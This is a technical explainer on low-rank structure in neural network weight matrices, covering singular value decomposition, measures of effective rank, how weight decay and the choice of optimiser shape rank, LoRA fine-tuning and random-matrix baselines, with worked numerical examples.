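# Low-rank structure in trained neural network weights and its limits under superposition

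## Rank, singular values and features: the background

A trained neural network stores what it has learned in weight matrices, rectangular tables that can hold millions of numbers. A weight matrix has low-rank structure when a sum of a few very simple matrices reproduces it, exactly or nearly. Engineers look for this structure because a low-rank matrix takes less memory. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network arrives at its outputs, look for it because a person might be able to read a few simple pieces one at a time, but could not read millions of numbers.

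A layer multiplies its input, an activation vector (a list of n numbers), by an m by n weight matrix W. The result is a list of m numbers, each a weighted sum of the n inputs, with weights from one row of W. Later layers repeat the process with their own matrices. The network usually applies a simple nonlinear function somewhere after each multiplication, but rank concerns only the multiplication itself.

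### Rank-one pieces and the singular value decomposition

The simplest nonzero matrix has rank one. It is the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. To apply it to an input x, take the dot product v·x, which measures how much of the direction v the input contains, and multiply u by that number. For example, let v = (1, 2) and u = (3, 0, −1). The input (4, 1) has dot product 6 with v, so the output is (18, 0, −6). The input (2, −1) is perpendicular to v, so the output is zero. Every output lies on the line through u. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes layers as "reading" from and "writing" to a shared vector. In the same terms, a rank-one matrix reads along v and writes along u.

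The rank of W is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to W. The rank cannot exceed the smaller of m and n, and a matrix that reaches this limit has full rank.

There are endlessly many ways to split a matrix into rank-one pieces. The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the split

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

in which every u and v has length one, the read directions v are perpendicular to each other, the write directions u are too, and the sizes run in order, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Every matrix has such a decomposition. The sizes are the singular values, and the number of nonzero ones equals the rank. An input that points exactly along v₁ comes out along u₁, stretched by σ₁. As Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, point out, a matrix has only one set of singular values but not only one set of directions. The signs of a pair u, v can flip together, and where two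 singular values are equal, any rotation of the two directions within their plane does equally well. The perpendicularity is a mathematical convention, and training does nothing to enforce it on the connections a network learns.

Truncation keeps the r largest pieces and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix W has singular values 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1. Its energy, the sum of the squared singular values, is 100 + 36 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 142, which is also the sum of the squared entries of W. Truncation to rank 1 keeps 100/142 of this energy, or 70.4%. Rank 2 keeps 136/142, or 95.8%, and rank 3 keeps 140/142, or 98.6%.

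By the Eckart–Young theorem, the truncated SVD has the smallest squared error of any matrix of rank r or less, so no other two pieces could approximate W more closely. The squared error is the sum of squared differences from W over all entries, and it equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, here 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

The theorem also holds if one measures error by the largest output difference that any input of length one can cause. The truncation error is then the first discarded singular value, σᵣ₊₁, which is 2 here. To prove that no rank-r matrix B has a smaller error, note that B sends to zero every input in some space of at least n − r dimensions. The first r + 1 read directions of W span a space of r + 1 dimensions. These dimensions add up to more than n, so the two spaces share some vector x of length one. Bx is zero and Wx has length at least σᵣ₊₁, so the error of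 B is at least σᵣ₊₁.

The best rank-r approximation in squared error is unique only when σᵣ is larger than σᵣ₊₁, so the example matrix has one best approximation at rank 2 and infinitely many at rank 4.

"Best" here means only lowest squared error, which weights every entry of W equally. This amounts to treating all input directions as equally common, but in a working network some are much more common than others. Truncation can therefore preserve most of the energy in W without preserving the network's function. In one experiment in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), a truncation that kept about 88% of the energy left the network performing at chance.

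### Why the exact rank of a trained matrix is uninformative

A trained weight matrix almost always has full rank when rank is measured exactly. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) give the general reason in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*. Real square matrices without full rank form a set of measure zero, so a matrix whose entries are drawn at random from a continuous distribution has full rank with probability one. Training starts from random entries and adds many small, noisy updates, so there is no reason to expect the result to fall exactly in that set.

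Exact rank is also sensitive to tiny changes in a matrix's entries. A matrix with singular values 10, 6, 0, 0, 0 has rank 2, but adding random noise of one part in a million to its entries raises the rank to 5 without noticeably changing any output. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call the rank ill-posed for this reason. To avoid this problem, numerical software counts only the singular values above a small threshold, but with a threshold near machine precision, a trained matrix still has nearly full rank.

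Singular values can fall quickly or slowly. *VeFA* (2025) reports that in CLIP ViT-B/16 (a model that matches images with text) and in the language models RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 Medium, roughly the top two-thirds of the singular directions hold more than 99% of the energy. The energy is somewhat concentrated, but two-thirds of several hundred directions is still many. *SMoA* (2026), drawing on measurements by Staats and colleagues, describes the spectra of pretrained language models as long-tailed, with no abrupt drop to near zero. Such a drop would have marked a natural rank for each matrix. Without one, the analyst has to ask how well an approximation of a given rank matches the original matrix.

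*VeFA* sets aside the directions with the smallest singular values as unlikely to hold anything meaningful. *SMoA*, however, cites the finding that removing small singular values can make a language model predict text worse, especially after fine-tuning. This finding deserves more weight because it comes from testing the effect of removing the values, whereas *VeFA* relies only on their size.

### Graded measures of rank

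Several measures of rank take into account how large each singular value is, not just whether it is zero. Papers use the term "effective rank" for any of these measures, which causes some confusion. The table gives the most common ones for the example matrix.

| Measure | Formula | Value for 10, 6, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of nonzero σᵢ | 5 |
| Rank at 95% energy | smallest r whose pieces hold 95% of Σσᵢ² | 2 |
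| Rank at 99% energy | the same with 99% | 4 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 142/100 = 1.42 |
| Nuclear norm over largest value | Σσᵢ / σ₁ | 20/10 = 2 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 3.45 |

The effective rank in the last row is calculated by first dividing each singular value by their sum, 20, which gives shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy of these shares, the standard measure of how evenly they are spread, is 1.238, and its exponential is the effective rank, 3.45. Five equal singular values would give 5, and a single nonzero one would give 1. Roy and Vetterli introduced the measure because an integer rank is useless to an optimisation method that needs a smooth quantity to minimise. Using shares of the squared singular values instead would give 2.15 for the same matrix, so a reported effective rank is hard to interpret without its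 formula.

Thibeault and colleagues show that the stable rank is at most the nuclear-norm ratio, which is at most the entropy-based measure, which is at most the exact rank. In the example, these are 1.42, 2, 3.45 and 5. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) also track the threshold rank, the number of singular values above a fixed cutoff. The example has a threshold rank of 3 with a cutoff of 1.5 and 5 with a cutoff of 0.5. Doubling every weight can change the threshold rank but doesn't change any measure in the table.

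The measures can differ greatly. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 has a stable rank of 199/100, or about 2, but truncation to rank 2 keeps only 101/199 of the energy, about 51%, and the entropy-based effective rank is 88. The stable rank is low because one direction is large, and the stable rank carries almost no information about the other ninety-nine. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) finds that the weight matrices of the language models Phi-2 and GPT-J generally have small stable ranks. These matrices could still have full exact rank, and truncating them could still work badly.

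Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, prefer the entropy-based measure for this reason. They trained LLaMA-type language models with a penalty that favours low rank, then truncated the weight matrices at various ranks. Truncating to the effective rank preserved the model's quality, but going lower degraded it sharply. That threshold may not hold generally, because the test model had been trained under a strong penalty of this kind. Even in that model, truncating the token embeddings and the output head to the effective rank did serious damage.

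All the graded measures are less robust than exact rank. Multiplying a matrix by an invertible one never changes its exact rank, but Ipsen and Saibaba show that it can move the stable rank from its minimum to its maximum. They also show that deleting a column can raise the stable rank. A diagonal matrix with entries 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 has stable rank 1.04, and dividing the first column by ten raises it to 5. Many real networks similarly rescale each coordinate of the activation vector by a learned factor just before a weight matrix. Elhage and colleagues note that one can fold these factors into the matrix without altering what the network computes. Folding them in does change the singular values, so two people who analyse the same network can correctly report different effective ranks if only one of them folded the factors in.

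### Storage and speed

A rank-r approximation of an m by n matrix is stored as two factors, one m by r and one r by n, which hold r(m + n) numbers in place of mn. A 768 by 3,072 matrix holds 2,359,296 numbers, and each unit of rank adds 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to the factors. The factors therefore save space only at rank 614 or below (2,359,296 / 3,840 = 614.4), out of a possible 768, and halving the storage requires rank 307 or below. For a square D by D matrix, the factors save space only below rank D/2. Keeping the top two-thirds of a square matrix's directions, as the 99% figure from *VeFA* would suggest, takes more storage than the original matrix.

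Storing fewer numbers does not necessarily make a network faster either. The factored form needs two matrix multiplications instead of one and must store an intermediate result between them. On a graphics processor, this overhead can offset the time saved on arithmetic. Andriianov and colleagues compressed their 500-million-parameter model by a factor of 1.89, which raised validation loss by 4%, but it ran only 1.18 times faster. The factored models were faster than the originals only when the processor handled large batches of inputs.

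### The matrices of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and its embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. Each layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into scores for the next token. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

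The layers come in two kinds, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention layer moves information between tokens and consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices together set how strongly one token draws on another, the value matrix extracts the information to move, and the output matrix writes it into the receiving token's residual stream. An MLP layer treats each token separately. Its up matrix expands the token's vector, typically fourfold. A nonlinear function then acts on the result, and the down matrix brings it back to the original size. In a small transformer with 768 dimensions and twelve heads, the query, key and value matrices of one head are each 64 by 768, the output matrix is 768 by 64, and the MLP matrices are 3,072 by 768 and 768 by 3,072.

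Analysts often multiply matrices that act one after another, and the product can have low rank only because the designer chose a small head dimension. The product of a head's output and value matrices is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64, the head dimension, because everything that passes through it must first fit into 64 numbers. At least 704 of its singular values are therefore zero, and they were zero before training began. The same is true of the product of the query and key matrices. Any finding about training has to concern the other 64 singular values, which are free to vary.

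This limit restricts what a head can compute. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*: a head cannot score two tokens by the plain dot product of their full vectors, because that would require a query-key product of full rank. In their experiments, transformers could not learn to fit a linear function from examples in the prompt unless the head dimension was close to the input dimension. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) had already linked the same limit to a drop in the performance of the language model BERT-large when more than eight heads shared its 1,024 dimensions. A low rank in these products may therefore reflect a constraint that hurts the network, and it is not evidence that the task is simple.

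### Features, superposition and the appeal of a few pieces

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image or the gender of a word. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) start from the hypothesis that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. In the paper, small networks learned to store five features in two dimensions when few features were active at once.

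If features are directions, a rank-one matrix could be interpreted as detecting one feature and writing another, which a person could describe in one sentence. A weight matrix that is the sum of ten such matrices would need ten sentences. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue that reverse engineering depends on some decomposition of this sort, because it lets a person reason about a model without holding all of it in mind.

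The hope of understanding a weight matrix through its singular components assumes that a few components are enough and that each corresponds to something the network uses as a unit. Either assumption can fail while the other holds, and singular values that fall quickly are evidence for the first but very little evidence for the second. Superposition makes the second even harder to infer from the first, because a matrix of rank at most 768 may connect thousands of features that overlap too much for each to have its own singular direction.

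## Choosing which matrix to test, and what training leads one to expect

To test a network for low-rank structure, an analyst must first choose a matrix. The usual candidates are the final weights W, the change from initialisation W − W₀ (W₀ is the random matrix at the start of training), the update that fine-tuning adds to a trained matrix, and the product of two matrices that act one after the other. These can have very different ranks in the same network, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

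Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*, note that papers also describe gradients and activations as low-rank. Activations are easy to confuse with weights, but if all the inputs to a layer lie in a ten-dimensional space, the products Wx span at most ten dimensions even when W has full rank. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, found that deeper networks produce embeddings (the activations just before the last layer) of lower effective rank, even before any training. This carries over to the product of all the weight matrices in a purely linear network, but it does not determine the rank of any single matrix in a nonlinear one.

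### A low-rank change inside a full-rank matrix

Suppose W₀ has rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (2, 0, 1). Its determinant is −3, so it has full rank. Training then adds the rank-one matrix uvᵀ, where u = (1, 0, 1) and v = (1, 1, 0). The result W has rows (2, 3, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (3, 1, 1), and its determinant is −5, so it has full rank too. The change made by training has rank one, but one cannot tell this from the rank of W. More generally, adding a matrix of rank k changes the rank by at most k, so a full-rank 1,000 by 1,000 matrix still has rank at least 990 after a rank-ten change.

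Graded measures have the same problem. If a 1,000 by 1,000 initial matrix has random entries with variance 1/1,000, its energy is about 1,000. A rank-one change with singular value 10 has energy 100. Truncating each matrix to rank 1 keeps all of the change's energy but only about 9% of the energy of the trained matrix W.

Subtracting W₀ solves this only if W still contains W₀ in full. Most training uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. After many steps, W contains only cW₀ for some c below one, so W − W₀ contains −(1 − c)W₀, a full-rank random matrix. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps of the common optimiser AdamW, c is about e⁻³, or 0.05. Subtracting W₀ would then put back noise that training had removed. Subtracting cW₀ avoids this, as does testing W itself once c is small.

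In fine-tuning, W₀ is the pretrained matrix. Balzano and colleagues point out that a pretrained matrix plus a low-rank update is generally not low-rank. The rank of the update therefore determines how compactly the difference between two versions of the model can be stored, but compressing the fine-tuned model depends on the rank of the whole matrix.

For an attention head, testing the product of the query and key matrices is usually better than testing each matrix separately. Multiplying the query matrix by an invertible matrix A, and the key matrix by the inverse of A's transpose, can greatly change the singular values of both matrices, but it leaves every attention score and the singular values of the product unchanged.

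### Weight decay on two factors

Weight decay affects a product of two matrices differently from a single matrix. In plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the training loss. For a single matrix, this sum is the energy, and penalizing it shrinks the singular values without setting any to zero. For a product AB, penalizing the two factors acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, which sets small singular values to zero.

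To see why, write ‖A‖² for the sum of squared entries of A, and let AB = USVᵀ be the SVD of the product. The nuclear norm of AB is the trace of UᵀABV, which is the product of UᵀA and BV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this trace is at most ‖UᵀA‖ ‖BV‖, which is at most ‖A‖ ‖B‖. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so

nuclear norm of AB ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

Equality holds when A = U√S and B = √S Vᵀ, because the squared entries of each factor then sum to the sum of the singular values. The nuclear norm is therefore the smallest penalty among all pairs of factors with the same product.

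If a product AB has singular values 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1, its nuclear norm is 20. When A and B are balanced, the squared entries of each sum to 20, and half the total is also 20. Doubling A and halving B leaves the product unchanged but makes the sums 80 and 5, which raises half the total to 42.5, so weight decay favours the balanced pair.

Training also reaches this balance. Let G be the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to the product, and λ the strength of the penalty. At any stationary point, GBᵀ + λA = 0 and AᵀG + λB = 0. Multiplying the first equation on the left by Aᵀ and the second on the right by Bᵀ gives λAᵀA = −AᵀGBᵀ = λBBᵀ, so AᵀA = BBᵀ, which is the condition for equality. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that the local minima of the two penalised losses correspond, once the limit on the product's rank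 is taken into account. They also show that under continuous-time gradient descent the gap between the penalties shrinks exponentially, provided the factors stay bounded, so the pressure towards low rank begins long before training converges.

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the best unpenalised product of its weight matrices has singular values 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1, a penalty of λ = 1.5 on the factors reduces them to 8.5, 4.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the rank falls from 5 to 3. The same penalty on a single matrix divides each value by 2.5, giving 4, 2.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, so the rank stays at 5.

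An attention head contains two such products, query-key and output-value. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay on the attention matrices alone. They measured the fraction of each product's singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. Stronger decay reduced this fraction for both products but did little to improve perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With decay on the MLP matrices fixed at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at a decay of 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03.

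They also found that the attention factors of Llama 2 7B, a released language model, were close to balanced. This is good evidence that weight decay acted as a nuclear-norm penalty during its training. But we cannot infer from it how many singular values the penalty removed, because balanced factors can have a product of any rank up to the head dimension.

In a larger and more recent experiment, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the default decay of 0.1 left the query-key and output-value products at nearly the full rank that the head dimension allows. Raising the decay to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product, while the output-value product stayed close to full rank. In their Llama-2 models,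 the rank of the output-value product barely changed at decays up to 1.0, then collapsed at higher decays, along with performance.

Two assumptions behind the theorem fail in these models. The first is that weight decay acts as a penalty on the loss. AdamW applies decay separately from the gradient step, and Kobayashi and colleagues show that this matches a penalised loss only under simplifying assumptions. The second is that the loss depends on the two factors only through their product. Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position before comparing them, so the scores depend on many products at once. There is no such rotation between the value and output matrices, so the theorem fits their product better, yet Han and colleagues found that product's rank the hardest to reduce. The identity correctly predicts the direction in which decay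 pushes the rank, but the size of the effect depends on how much the training loss rises as the rank falls.

*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) calculates that size for a model simple enough to solve. The theory predicts the full set of singular values after training, including a group at exactly zero and a few isolated large ones. The paper also finds that training the factors gives better predictions than training the product directly. But its model has one head, uses the same matrix for queries and keys, and takes random Gaussian vectors as tokens. Language models trained on real text meet none of these conditions.

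### Small batches and forgetting

Most weight matrices, including those in MLP layers, have a nonlinear function on at least one side, so the identity for products does not apply to them. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) gives a different argument that covers them. It concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using the gradient on a small random batch of examples.

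For one example, the gradient of a fully connected layer's matrix is an error vector times the layer's input, which has rank one. A batch of B examples therefore gives an update of rank at most B. With learning rate μ and weight decay λ, each step also multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ. After n steps, W consists of the old matrix times (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ, plus n updates whose sum has rank at most Bn. For large n the old part is negligible, so W is close to a matrix of rank Bn. Choosing n so that the relative error is at most ε gives a rank of at most

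mB ln(2/ε) / (2μλ),

where m is the number of places in each example where the layer applies the matrix. It is 1 for a fully connected layer and the number of image patches for a convolutional one. The proof also assumes that the norm of W settles down late in training, which Galanti and colleagues confirmed in their own runs.

The bound does not depend on the width of the network, the data or the starting weights, but it is very loose. In a test on a network 10,000 units wide, with B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008, the formula gives a rank of about 7,100 for a 30% error in norm and about 11,200 for a 10% error. The second figure is higher than the matrix's maximum possible rank.

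The formula implies that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay should all lower the rank. Galanti and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They measured rank as the number of singular values above one-thousandth of the largest, averaged over layers. All three changes lowered it. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on rank, as expected from the argument. They saw the same trends in other convolutional networks, in MLPs and in a small vision transformer. Smaller batches also improved test accuracy, but Galanti and colleagues concluded that a network doesn't need low rank to do well on new data.

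These trends are better evidence than the bound itself, because they show that training settings affect rank in practice. The measured ranks were far below anything the formula could guarantee, so some other mechanism may account for much of the low rank.

The bound does not limit the rank of weight matrices in large language models. A transformer applies each matrix to every token, so mB is the number of tokens in a batch. With a million tokens per batch and weights that shrink by 0.003% per step, the formula bounds the rank at about 10¹¹ for 10% error, but the matrices have only a few thousand rows. The argument also fails earlier in the derivation for AdamW, which divides each entry of the update by that entry's own running scale and so generally raises the update's rank.

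### Classes that collapse to points

Late in training, a classifier tends to map all examples of a class to nearly the same activation vector, which is called neural collapse. In *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) use a short argument to derive a related drop in the rank of the weights, called neural rank collapse.

When training with weight decay reaches a stationary point, the decay cancels the gradient. Each weight matrix is then proportional to its gradient, which is an average of rank-one matrices, one per example. If the activations at some layer have collapsed to K distinct points, with one label each, the gradient at each later layer averages only K distinct rank-one matrices, so every later weight matrix has rank at most K. In a ten-class network with layers 512 units wide, those later matrices would have rank 10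 or less.

Real classes do not collapse completely. Zangrando and colleagues show that the distance from W to the nearest matrix of rank K or less is at most (M/λ) times the variance within the clusters, where λ is the weight decay and M measures how sharply the gradient curves as an activation changes. The bound has no first-order term because deviations from a cluster's centre average to zero. If M stays the same, halving the spread of each cluster cuts the bound to a quarter, and halving the weight decay doubles it. When they trained four-layer networks on ten artificial clusters, every weight matrix had a rank of essentially 10 once the clusters were tight enough.

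The number of classes is only an upper estimate of the rank. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) studies a standard simplified model in which the optimiser can choose the input features freely. When this model has more than two layers and more than two classes, full neural collapse is no longer the best solution, because weight decay favours structures of even lower rank. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* extends this result to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and proves that the number of non-negligible singular values stays within a fixed limit as depth grows.

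An experiment with random labels supports the link between rank and classes. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained an MLP on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. It reached zero training error with both, but its middle layers had a much higher effective rank with random labels. Images with the same random label have nothing else in common, so the network cannot group them until it has memorised them.

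The stationary-point equation also implies that a first-layer matrix proportional to its gradient has rows that are combinations of its training inputs, so it maps any input perpendicular to all of them to zero. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* explores this consequence and shows that two shallow nonlinear networks, or two deep linear ones, can be merged by adding their weights if they were trained on nearly perpendicular sets of inputs. The merged network performs as well on each dataset as the network trained on that dataset alone.

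None of this gives a useful prediction for a language model, whose "classes" are the possible next tokens. There are typically tens of thousands of these, more than the width of most models, so a rank limit of K excludes nothing. Developers also usually stop training well before a stationary point, often after a single pass through most of the data.

### Measured changes in trained networks

Balzano and colleagues show the singular values of the change from initialisation in four kinds of network: a deep linear network and an MLP trained on handwritten digits, and the convolutional network VGG and the vision transformer ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10. In each one, training changed a small portion of the singular values and left the others small and almost constant. A proof for deep linear networks shows that if the target matrix has low rank, every update to a given layer stays within the same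 low-dimensional subspace. They acknowledge that the theory is almost entirely limited to linear networks.

The measurements are also weak evidence about the middle layers of a language model. They cover only the penultimate layer, and deeper layers tend to show more low-rank structure than shallow ones. Both datasets have ten classes, so the argument from neural collapse would already lead one to expect a rank of around ten.

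Yunis and colleagues studied a wider range of models, though they measured the final weights W rather than the change. They followed an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model through training. The effective rank of nearly every matrix fell, and stronger weight decay made it fall further. In a small transformer that learned modular addition, the fall coincided with sudden success on unseen examples. Their version of effective rank omits the exponential and divides the entropy by the exact rank, so the matrix with singular values 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1 scores 0.25 instead of 3.45.

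They also checked whether each layer's write directions line up with the next layer's read directions, as much of the linear theory assumes. In their networks, the directions were not aligned at the start and became only weakly aligned later. Rank fell anyway, so the explanation from linear networks is probably incomplete.

Even when the change in W during training is low-rank, it depends on the random initial weights. The gradient for one layer passes through the other layers' initial weights, which also affect the size of each layer's input. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) has to include this dependence to calculate the singular values of trained linear networks. Treating W as random noise plus an independent low-rank signal is therefore an approximation.

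### LoRA as evidence about updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing a pretrained matrix and training only a low-rank update, stored as two factors. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update has 65,536 trainable numbers, 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) recounts that in the original experiments, LoRA with 37.7 million trained parameters matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the tasks tested. Many people took this as evidence that fine-tuning is naturally low-rank.

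LoRA showed that a good low-rank update exists for those tasks, but the available evidence suggests that unrestricted fine-tuning often does not produce one. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2024 study of the language model Llama-2-7B by Biderman and colleagues, in which the updates from full fine-tuning needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update to account for 90% of their variance. The difference between a base model and its fully fine-tuned version is therefore unlikely to have a rank as low as 8.

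Low-rank updates are not always enough either. In the same study, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning in both instruction tuning and continued pretraining on new text. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also describes a comparison that gave both methods the same training procedure and 10 to 20 random seeds. LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

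A very low rank seems to be enough for some tasks. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), rank 4 did as well as rank 64 while training 0.26% of the larger model's parameters. Full fine-tuning of that model scored 0.018 higher, with an uncertainty of 0.060 over three seeds. For the smaller model, the uncertainty was 0.151. The similarity of scores across ranks is fairly convincing, but three seeds could easily be too few to detect a modest advantage for full fine-tuning.

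Performance at different LoRA ranks is also a poor measure of the rank a task requires. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites a case in which raising the rank from 16 to 32 lowered Phi3's accuracy from 81.8% to 80.3%. Every rank-16 update is also available at rank 32, so the higher rank cannot have ruled out a good solution. The drop must come from optimisation or from how well the result generalised.

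### The optimiser's effect on rank

Recent work on an optimiser called Muon shows how much rank can depend on the training method. Muon takes a running average of the gradients for each matrix and sets all the average's singular values to roughly one before applying the update, so weak directions grow as fast as strong ones. For example, an average with singular values 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1 becomes an update with five equal singular values, and the stable rank rises from 1.42 to 5.

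Weights trained with Muon usually end up with a higher rank as well. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) compares Muon with Adam on three networks that classify 3D shapes. Muon gave a higher stable rank and effective rank in most layers. *Muon$^p$* (2026) tests a variant that only partly equalises the update's singular values. The average effective rank of the weights fell slowly under Muon and much more sharply under the variant. Because the two methods differ mainly in how far they equalise the update, this is fairly direct evidence that equalising keeps the rank high. In *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), equalising only the largest singular values was enough to keep the spectrum of the weights stable, so the main effect comes from stopping a few strong directions from dominating each update.

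The size of the difference depends on the task. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) trained a small language model on Shakespeare and found that its stable rank collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon. Muon also reached a lower validation loss. In a vision transformer of the same size trained on CIFAR-10, AdamW did not collapse the rank, and it performed better than Muon.

The collapse under AdamW can be consistent with the nearly full-rank attention products that Han and colleagues found with the same optimiser. The two results use different measures, and a matrix of nearly full rank can have a small stable rank. They also come from models of very different sizes. Most of the Muon comparisons likewise involve small networks, so they do not establish how large the effect is in a frontier language model. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that the task alone determines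 the rank of W, since two networks can learn the same task from the same data and end with different ranks.

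## Comparing the singular values with those of a random matrix

The singular values of any matrix decline when sorted from largest to smallest, so the decline alone is not evidence of learning. Interpreting a spectrum therefore requires knowing what a random matrix of the same shape would give. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the top two-thirds of the singular directions hold about 97% of the energy, and the top half hold about 89%. For a square matrix, the 99% that *VeFA* reported for the top two-thirds is only about two percentage points above the value for a random matrix.

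### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Take an m by n matrix, with m no larger than n, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. Marchenko and Pastur showed in 1967 that as m and n grow in a fixed ratio, the singular values ν fill the interval between

ν₋ = s(√n − √m) and ν₊ = s(√n + √m)

with density √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π m s² ν). The entries do not have to be Gaussian, as long as very large ones are rare enough.

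For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, √m is 27.7 and √n is 55.4, so the singular values lie between about 27.7s and 83.1s. Each row has length close to 55.4s, so if the rows were exactly perpendicular, every singular value would be close to 55.4s. Random rows are only roughly perpendicular, and their small overlaps make the largest singular value about three times the smallest.

In a square random matrix, the lower edge is zero and the density of singular values is a quarter circle from 0 to 2s√n. A singular value near zero is therefore ordinary in a square matrix, but in a 768 by 3,072 matrix it would mean that something had shrunk that direction.

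The upper edge is sharp even at moderate sizes. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) estimates that random fluctuation moves the largest squared singular value by only a percent or two once the matrix has 400 columns.

### Outliers as signal, bulk as noise

Researchers usually assume that W is a low-rank signal plus a matrix of independent noise. The singular values of the noise fill the interval between the edges, called the bulk. Each strong enough component of the signal adds one singular value above the bulk, called an outlier, and researchers take the number of outliers as the rank of what the network learned.

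How strong is sufficiently strong? For a signal of a few pieces, a piece of size θ produces an outlier only if θ exceeds s(mn)^¼, which is 39.2s for the 768 by 3,072 matrix. The outlier then appears at

√((θ² + ms²)(θ² + ns²)) / θ.

A piece of size 60s appears at 90s because the noise inflates it. The noise also tilts its directions, so the observed read direction has a cosine of 0.66 with the true one, and the observed write direction 0.82. A piece of size 30s produces no outlier, and the leading singular directions barely overlap with its directions. *How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026) derives a similar threshold for detecting a signal hidden in averaged token embeddings. *Boundary Between Noise and Information Applied to Filtering Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Staats, 2024) corrects for the inflation by shrinking the large singular values, and also removes the small ones. This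 filter made networks trained on partly wrong labels noticeably more accurate on new data.

Small image classifiers fit the model well. Martin and Mahoney trained a three-layer MLP on CIFAR-10 and plotted the squared singular values of one layer. Before training, the largest was about 3.2. After training, most of the values still formed a bulk of about the same width, but several lay above it, the largest at about 7.2. Their sum hardly changed, so the stable rank, which is the sum divided by the largest value, fell by about half.

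Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) tested the bulk more strictly in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*. In a random matrix, neighbouring singular values repel each other, so very small gaps are rare, and the distribution of the gaps does not depend on that of the entries. The gaps in their trained networks, including the large image classifiers AlexNet and VGG, matched this distribution. They also tested the entries of each read direction, which should look Gaussian if the direction is random. In a layer 512 units wide, only the directions with the largest singular values failed this test.

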